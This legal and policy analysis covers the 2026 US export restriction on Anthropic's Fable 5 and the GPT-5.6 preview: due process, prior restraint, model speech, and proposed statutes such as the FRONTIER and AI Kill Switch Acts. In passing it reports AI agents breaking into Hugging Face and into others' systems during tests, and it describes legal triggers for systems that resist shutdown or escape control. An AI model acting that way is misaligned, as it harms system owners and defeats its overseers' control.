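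The government could reply that the order concerned exports. The Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and courts have repeated the point since. An order that stopped future sales to France might therefore take away nothing that due process protects. The reply covers only part of what happened, because Commerce also barred foreigners living in the United States and disrupted contracts that Anthropic had already signed.

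Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts are unlikely to recognise a protected interest in developing a model that does not yet exist. A finished model is different, because the developer owns it and no law requires a licence to release it.

A customer left out of a preview has a much weaker claim. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him neither a reason nor a hearing, because he hoped for another year but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to that year. A security firm that wanted a place in the GPT-5.6 preview is in the same position, and without published criteria it cannot argue in court that it qualified.

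Legion LegalTech had access until June and sued after losing it, so it had more than a hope of access. But Commerce had given the order to Anthropic, not to Legion. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when officials withdrew the home's certification, even though they faced having to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

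This rule has a practical basis, since officials could not hold hearings for hundreds of millions of users and the developer will usually argue for keeping its model available anyway. But users are less well represented if the developer gives in. OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6, so nobody in the talks had much reason to speak for the firms that were left out.

### The *Mathews* test

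The usual test for how much procedure the government owes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials decided that he had recovered. He argued that they should have held a hearing before stopping his payments. To decide such cases, judges weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help
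- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, but he had received more procedure than Anthropic did. Before making a final decision, officials summarised the evidence for him, let his representative see the medical reports and allowed him to reply in writing. He could also have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. Anthropic got three calls in one day, then a letter with no technical details. It had no comparable way to recover eighteen days of lost sales.

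Anthropic's private interest was large financially, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can survive a short interruption better than a disabled man can survive without an income. Its case is strongest on the risk of a mistake. Londoño points out that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the order. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, says that weaker models with the same vulnerability had been public since October 2025. Officials could have checked this in hours by trying Amazon's method on an older model. According to Frazier, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said the information Fable 5 had produced was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. A short hearing would have given officials a chance to consider both points.

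An oral explanation of the evidence can be adequate. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school suspending a pupil for up to ten days must tell him the accusation, explain the evidence and listen to his side, which can all happen in one conversation. Amodei was able to argue his side, but officials do not seem to have explained their evidence very clearly, since Anthropic was unsure which report had led to the order.

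Due process also requires some warning of what the law forbids. Frazier notes that a few scholars had suggested officials might use export controls against AI models, but developers were not planning for it.

The government has a very strong interest in preventing a serious attack, and courts let officials act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous model. That seems right for the first few days, but an emergency only justifies postponing a hearing. Anthropic's two weeks of talks with officials were useful, but the officials who had issued the order also decided whether to lift it.

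### A short hearing in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the timing of a hearing matters. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day and that the order lasts eighteen days, for a total of $360 million. Suppose also that officials acting on a sudden warning are wrong 30% of the time. Without a hearing, the expected cost of error is then 30% of $360 million, or $108 million per order.

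A two-day hearing costs $1 million and catches half the mistakes. If the danger is real, attacks cause an average of $50 million in damage each day the model stays available.

| Expected effect | Hearing before the order | Hearing in the first two days of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching mistaken orders | $54 million | $48 million |
| Cost of the hearing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Damage while a dangerous model stays available | $70 million | None |
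| Net result | $17 million loss | $47 million gain |

Holding the hearing before the order saves an innocent developer slightly more, because its model never goes offline. But it leaves a dangerous model available for two more days, so it would be the better choice only if attacks caused less than about $4 million in damage a day.

A hearing can also produce the wrong answer. If it wrongly cleared 2% of dangerous models, which then stayed available for the other sixteen days, the gain from the later hearing would fall to about $36 million. The hearing would then be worthwhile only if officials' first judgment was wrong at least about 10% of the time. In June, they were relying on one company's warning and a day of consultation, so an error rate as low as 10% seems optimistic.

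For Fable 5, a hearing on the following Monday or Tuesday would have been a reasonable compromise. GPT-5.6 is an easier case. Officials had seen the model for about a month and the public did not have it yet, so hearing OpenAI's objections before deciding on the limited preview would not have exposed anyone to an attack.

### *Ralls* and secret evidence

The Ralls case is the best response to officials who say they cannot explain a national security decision. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted military airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, froze the projects, and President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had met officials and submitted arguments, but nobody had shown it the evidence.

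In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated due process. The government had to tell Ralls about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president prohibited its wind farm deal. Meetings were not enough, because Ralls could not answer concerns it did not know about. The government could keep classified evidence secret, and the judges would not review whether the wind farms were a threat.

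This ruling could help Anthropic. The evidence against Fable 5 apparently began with a report by Amazon's researchers, and a private company's report does not become classified because the government relies on it. The NSA's analysis of the report may well have been classified, but under *Ralls* that would not justify withholding the rest of the evidence.

Companies could choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal, and the court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by completing the purchase without doing so first. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without review under the voluntary framework should still be able to demand notice and evidence if officials later order it to withdraw the model.

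Anthropic could also argue that it can still sue even though the June directive has ended. CFIUS's freeze on the wind farms lasted only 57 days, but the D.C. Circuit let Ralls challenge it anyway, because such orders end before courts can finish reviewing them and Ralls might face another. The June directive was even shorter, and Anthropic might face another because it keeps releasing models. Legion could try the same argument, but it would also have to overcome the objection that the directive affected it indirectly.

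But winning such a case might not help a developer much. The ruling came almost two years after Obama's order, and the judges did not cancel the order but told the government to provide the missing procedure. Seeing the evidence after two years is almost no use to a company whose model will be out of date in six months, unless it can get a faster, temporary ruling.

*Ralls* is also less useful to developers if most of the evidence is classified. The NSA's benchmark for covered models is secret, for example, so a developer might learn the result without learning the reasons for it. Being labelled "covered" probably does not by itself trigger due process, since the developer can still legally release the model.

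In September 2026, the same court rejected Anthropic's due process claim over the Pentagon's procurement decision. A company has a weaker claim to future government contracts than to sales it is already making, so a challenge to the June directive could still succeed, though Anthropic could not count on it.

### What courts can still review

People usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary, poorly explained or made without the required public comment. The 2018 export law exempts Commerce's export controls from most of that Act, including the sections on public comment and court review. Courts are therefore less able to hear critics' most common complaints about the June directive than other complaints about it.

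The exemption does not stop every claim. In *Ralls*, the government relied on a law barring courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that the law did not bar a constitutional challenge to the procedure, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The export exemption does not mention constitutional claims either.

A company can also argue that the Commerce Secretary exceeded his powers. The D.C. Circuit allowed such a claim under an older export law in *Dart v. United States* (1988). But the company must show a plain violation of the statute, which is much harder than showing that the Secretary probably misread it. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass".

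| Claim | Likely prospects |
|---|---|
| Commerce acted arbitrarily or skipped public comment | The export law blocks it |
| Commerce exaggerated the danger | Very poor, because judges defer on security |
| Commerce had no power over hosted models | Possible, but the violation must be plain |
| Commerce withheld the unclassified evidence | The best claim, if Anthropic can show that it lost property |
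| Commerce unlawfully restricted speech | Uncertain |
| Officials left a customer out of a preview without giving reasons | Very poor as a due process claim |

A customer excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview might have an argument that Anthropic does not. Officials did not use export law to limit the preview, so that law's exemption would not protect their choice of customers. The customer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that no statute let an agency approve OpenAI's customers. It would first have to prove that an agency had made a final decision, and the White House insists that companies decide for themselves. The withheld messages about partners "cleared for pre-release access" could be important evidence on that point.

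### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before publication. American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what the government stopped.

The best-known case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Mark and Scher take the case to require proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, but that phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart. In its own short opinion, the Court said only that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it.

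In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a district judge, at the government's request, stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials who hold back one AI model face the same difficulty if a rival's model can do the same things.

A licensing system can be a prior restraint even if officials approve most applications. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the system down because it lacked basic safeguards. The Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected speech, that any ban before a court ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. Later cases also required clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.

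The arrangement for AI models would do badly under these rules. It has no public standards and puts no time limit on a preview or an export order. Developers have little access to the courts, and under the export rule Lutnick used, the burden is on them, not the government.

The White House could answer that a voluntary review restrains nobody. Under the coercion cases, that depends on whether developers can safely refuse.

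Even a compulsory review might not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in parks. The city did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit, because it was not judging what anyone planned to say. It still needed adequate standards. Officials who test only a model's hacking ability could likewise say they are not judging the opinions in its output. That would be a good argument against the strict court deadlines, but probably not against publishing a standard.

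### Whether a model is speech

The closest precedent is a dispute over earlier export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding.

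The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, because Bernstein's case was about source code, which programmers can read. Mark and Scher, however, read the decision as denying object code protection. Other appeals courts have also treated code as speech to some extent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

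Model weights are harder to describe as speech. Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them number by number. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib adds that a model learns its weights in training and that humans cannot interpret them.

A ban on a digital song would plainly restrict speech, even though the song's file is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, so unreadability alone cannot settle whether model weights are speech. But a musician meant to express what is in the song, while it is much less clear whose expression is in the weights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that it is the developer's. He compares choosing training data and guardrails to editing, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*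 (2024).

For Fable 5, the answers matter more than the weights, since Anthropic never published the weights. Barthold also relies on the right to receive information. The Supreme Court upheld a version of this right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court was protecting the readers, so it did not matter that the authors were abroad. On this view, an American can have a right to read an AI's answer even if the AI has no right to speak.

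This would give customers their own claim, which due process mostly does not. The claim is fairly good for a student who loses access to a model's explanations of politics. It is weaker for a security firm that wants GPT-5.6 to search software for flaws, because the firm wants a tool more than ideas.

Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a panel on Capitol Hill in September that some of what developers do is expressive, but not everything is speech (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). The courts will probably reach a similar view. They could treat a model's essay as speech and its attack on a bank's computers as conduct, even though both come from the same weights.

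If so, a judge would probably accept that officials may restrict hacking ability, but would ask whether they had restricted much more speech than they needed to. The June directive looks vulnerable because it stopped foreigners from using the models for anything, including essays and translations. Anthropic's new classifier later proved to be a much narrower remedy. The government could fairly reply that nobody had that classifier on 12 June, though this would help it defend the first days of the order more than the last ones.

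### Mark and Scher on approval regulation

Mark and Scher consider a formal system in which developers would need government approval to release a model. They conclude that courts would probably allow it, even if models are speech, as long as it had safeguards like those in *Freedman*. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because no agency has clear authority to run it.

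The authors support this kind of regulation, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. They had a motive to find the power in existing law, so their conclusion that it isn't there is more persuasive.

They are probably right that a narrow approval system could survive. They rely partly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to support the government's interest in preventing future harm. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without demanding proof that an attack was near. But that ban applied only to people working with named groups, while an approval system for models would affect every user. The case is therefore a good reason to think judges would defer to the government on how dangerous a model is, but weaker support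 for letting officials cut off every user's access.

Their argument for a new law relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The argument is convincing for a permanent licensing system but less certain for one emergency export order, because Congress gave Commerce broad powers over exports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply in national security and foreign policy cases. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, treats it as an open question whether courts will apply the doctrine to AI.

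Mark and Scher wrote nine months before the June directive and examined the Defense Production Act as a possible source of power much more closely than export law. In their summary, they called the due process concerns about approval regulation "negligible", which looks too relaxed after June. Their detailed discussion is better, where they say that officials would normally have to give a developer a hearing before ending its licence.

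Some of their advice would reduce the protection developers get. They suggest that licences expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires a permanent right to one. A developer whose licence had run out might then be in Roth's position, with only a hope of renewal. They also want Congress to exempt the rules for AI models from public comment, because comment periods take months and models change quickly. Delay is a problem, but outsiders would lose their main chance to point out a bad standard before officials started using it.

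### Cato's case for limits on sanctions

Londoño (2026) worries more about officials than about models. In his October article for the Cato Institute, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits", which puts protected expression at risk. He considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

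The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how the risk to expression could grow. An administration might begin by asking a developer to prove that its model will not help anyone build a cyber weapon. A later one could use the same power over releases to demand changes to the model's output. There is no public evidence that officials asked for such changes in 2026. But a developer that needs permission to earn money from a new model would find it hard to refuse, and if the conditions were secret, the public might not find out.

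Londoño is mostly right about export orders, which are hard to challenge in court. He is less right about sanctions in general, since a judge struck down the Pentagon's first measures against Anthropic as retaliation. But that ruling took six months, too long to protect the company when it most needed it.

His emphasis on expression may make the argument needlessly hard to win. An earlier Cato Institute commentary said that "AI tools are speech", and courts may well reject such a broad claim. Anthropic's contracts are property whether or not Claude's answers are speech. A company that wants to see the evidence against its model can therefore rely on due process without first persuading a judge that the model's answers are speech.

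## Laws that would keep the review and meet the objections

A statute could settle much of what the courts have left open: who may hold back a model, on what grounds, for how long, and how the developer can object. Three AI companies, several members of Congress and a think tank put forward proposals in the summer of 2026. None has become law, and even the most detailed would have fixed only part of what went wrong in June.

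### Anthropic's proposal

On 10 June, two days before it received the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic proposed giving the government legal power to block dangerous AI models. Axios said in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

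The framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that could worsen those three dangers. They would publish a summary of the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review. A government agency could act if:

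- the company had not completed or published the required work
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator got too little time or access
- the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that was already public.

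Anthropic suggests several limits on this power and leaves legislators to choose among them. One option would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. In an emergency, it could impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Another would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and ignore anything about a developer that has no bearing on its models' dangers. That rule would address the suspicion that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

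Another, more questionable option would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so officials would depend on the company or its evaluator to find the danger. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, after the release. Under this rule, officials probably could not have acted unless Anthropic or its evaluator had agreed that the bypass was serious, even if the NSA had been right to worry. It seems better to let the agency act for a few days and then make it persuade a judge.

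### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a real danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The procedure has four steps:

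1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger. He must first let the developer respond or fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. The order expires after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information he relied on and prove that the evidence is adequate.
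3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written facts and reasons, which he must publish, with redactions where necessary. It lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, but has to make a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order must state what would get it lifted and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Congress receives a copy within three days.

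This would have helped Anthropic in June, though less than it first appears. Lutnick would have had to tell the company on 12 June what to fix. But a ruling after a hearing could have come as late as 12 July, and the real order ended on 30 June. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer within 14 days. He would have made both decisions himself, although a hearing officer he picked could have run the hearing. No court could have reviewed the provisional order before he issued a final one, unless Anthropic argued that the Act itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A claim that Lutnick had acted in retaliation would probably have had to wait for the final order. He also would not have had to publish the provisional order while it was in force. A right to see a judge within about a week would fix the most serious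 of these problems.

The bill's best feature is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", which might include a request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. A developer could sue to stop an action that broke the rule. However, the clause applies only if officials act substantially because of a catastrophic risk. Lutnick could say he was worried about foreign military intelligence, or some smaller danger, and keep using export law, so officials would face fewer limits when their reasons were weaker.

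The bill does little for customers. An order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could again let a hundred organisations use a model and exclude everyone else, without publishing selection criteria. Only the developer can ask for a hearing.

Outside emergencies, the bill leaves most of the checking to private organisations. The largest developers would have to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, and an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would not need permission to release a model.

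### The AI Kill Switch Act and a congressional override

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, but only after an incident, such as the system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, interfering with a lawful shutdown or escaping its operator's control.

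Neither the Fable 5 bypass nor GPT-5.6's hacking ability would have counted. The summer's break-ins might not have counted either, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill therefore gives officials no way to hold a model back while defenders make repairs.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. If the Secretary did not answer the request within five days, it would fail automatically. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not entitle the company to written reasons. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill gives no deadline. One useful rule for customers would require the company to tell users, as far as practicable, about an order and how it may affect them.

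The Center for American Progress considers both bills early attempts. It proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override him. It has not proposed a time limit or a standard of danger, so it is unclear how much discretion officials would have. But it wants its safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the gap that export law leaves in the FRONTIER Act.

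A congressional override would be a weak check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a bill and sending it to the president. A president who had just restricted a model would presumably veto that bill, so canceling the order would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress would have more control if every order expired after, say, 30 days unless legislators voted to extend it. But if Congress failed to vote in time, a dangerous model could become available again.

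### An industry regulator or a compulsory test

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. Independent directors and company representatives would sit on its board. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year and report to the FARO confidentially.

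The proposed watchdog would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis published a similar plan in July and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. The White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

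Google has said little about appeals. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests that a developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. He would give independent members a majority of two or three seats, because companies might otherwise write rules to suit themselves. He also thinks Congress would have to pass a statute to make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

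Other critics doubt that better board rules would be enough. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the idea but cites the newspaper's earlier criticism of such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem.

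Google's proposal would keep the 2026 arrangement, which is its bigger weakness as an answer to the objections. The FARO would "complement – but not supplant" the programmes that give security agencies early access to models. The NSA could keep reviewing models under unpublished rules while the FARO audited paperwork.

Another June framework, apparently OpenAI's, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Many critics want this separation between reviewing models and blocking them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

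### The proposals against the six objections

| Objection | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for American Progress | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Met | Met for catastrophic risks | Met after an incident | Met | Met for the FARO, if Congress passes a statute |
| Voluntariness | Mostly met, by stated duties | Partly met, if a developer dares to sue | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
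| Fairness to customers | Not met | Not met | Users get notice | Not met | Not met |
| Fairness to developers | Met, if Congress adopts the equal-treatment rule | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met, through disclosure and courts | Depends on the board |
| Secrecy | Mostly met | Met for final orders | Mostly not met | Met in principle | Partly met, since audits stay confidential |
| Due process | Met, if a court must approve | Mostly met, but slowly | Partly met | Met in principle | Unclear |

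None of the five proposals sets criteria for choosing the first customers, although the lack of criteria is the objection that involves the most people who had no say. A few sentences in a statute could do much to meet it by requiring published criteria, a way to apply and an end date for every limited preview that the government asks for.

### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two U.S. House committees on 23 July (LegiScan (2026), in *FRONTIER Act*). The House received the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the same day. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House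 Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for voting on a bipartisan AI bill, apparently the FRONTIER Act, and said the vote might wait until next year (Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Neither House bill is known to have had a committee vote since. Unless the current Congress passes them, both will die when the new one convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full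 Senate, so a law that limits Trump's powers needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

State law is another obstacle. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The FRONTIER Act arguably is not.

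### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required many AI services to go through a government process before launch. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers chatbots for the general public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, calls the process a filing, but it works much like licensing.

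China's rules are more public than America's, so a Chinese start-up can find out more about the test it faces than an American one can about the NSA's. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 kinds of risk and requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse. The regulator also publishes lists of services that have completed the filing process.

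Yet published rules have not removed officials' discretion in China. The listed risks include content that violates "core socialist values", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any political criticism, and a rejected company is unlikely to get help from courts that answer to the Communist Party. An American statute with a vague standard would cause a milder form of this problem. That is a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's numbers for deaths and damage to a phrase like "significant risk", though officials would still have to guess how likely the deaths were.

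### Europe's duties without prior approval

The European Union's AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model without prior approval. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

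The Commission can evaluate the model and, in serious cases, demand that the developer restrict or recall it. Developers generally have a right to know the exact grounds for such a demand and at least ten working days to reply, except in an emergency. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how officials use them.

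The EU shows that a government can have strong powers over AI models without approving each launch or customer. Officials keep some discretion because they can also designate a model below the threshold, but the AI Act lists the factors they must consider. The drawbacks are that defenders get no guaranteed head start and that recalling a model does not retrieve open weights. The United States could add a short period of compulsory early testing to the European approach, roughly as OpenAI's framework seems to do.

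### Objections to legislating

Statutes go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the Act will not cover those models until Congress amends it. Definitions in words can also cause problems. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. Google and Anthropic suggest replacing the computing threshold with ones based on capability, which an agency could update. That would keep the law current but give officials back some discretion, so the agency should have to publish each proposed change and invite comments before adopting it.

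A clear power may also be easier to abuse than an improvised one. Officials risk embarrassment and a lawsuit when they stretch export law, but they might routinely use an explicit power to stop models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they now issue two improvised orders a year and get 30% of them wrong. A statute that halved the error rate would reduce the number of wrongful orders only if officials issued fewer than four orders a year under it. This is why expiry dates and court review matter more than the grant of power itself. The objection is weaker than it would be if the improvised power were going away, because Commerce will still have export law if Congress does nothing.

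Some critics oppose any licence, however carefully Congress writes it. They expect the largest companies to shape the rules and future officials to attach political conditions. The two House bills partly meet their objection, because a developer doesn't need permission and can go ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it. Thomas's version of the industry regulator is closer to a licence, since models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them. OpenAI and Google would help elect the regulator's board, so a libertarian who objects to the government holding that power may not think it much better for the board to hold it.

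A different objection is that reviewing releases misses models that a company uses only internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an article for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The year's events support him, since the companies found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, and their models broke into other people's systems during tests. Under the June order, the thirty days of early access lead up to a release to partners, so they might never apply to a model that a company doesn't release. The Chinese rules do not cover models that a company keeps from the public, and the European rules mostly exempt purely internal use.

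The FRONTIER Act goes furthest here, because large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the Commerce Secretary could order them to stop. Reporting is a fairly light burden, but an order to stop is much heavier because it could halt a company's research before it had a product, and no customer would notice. The 45 days without a judge would be even harder to defend for such an order.
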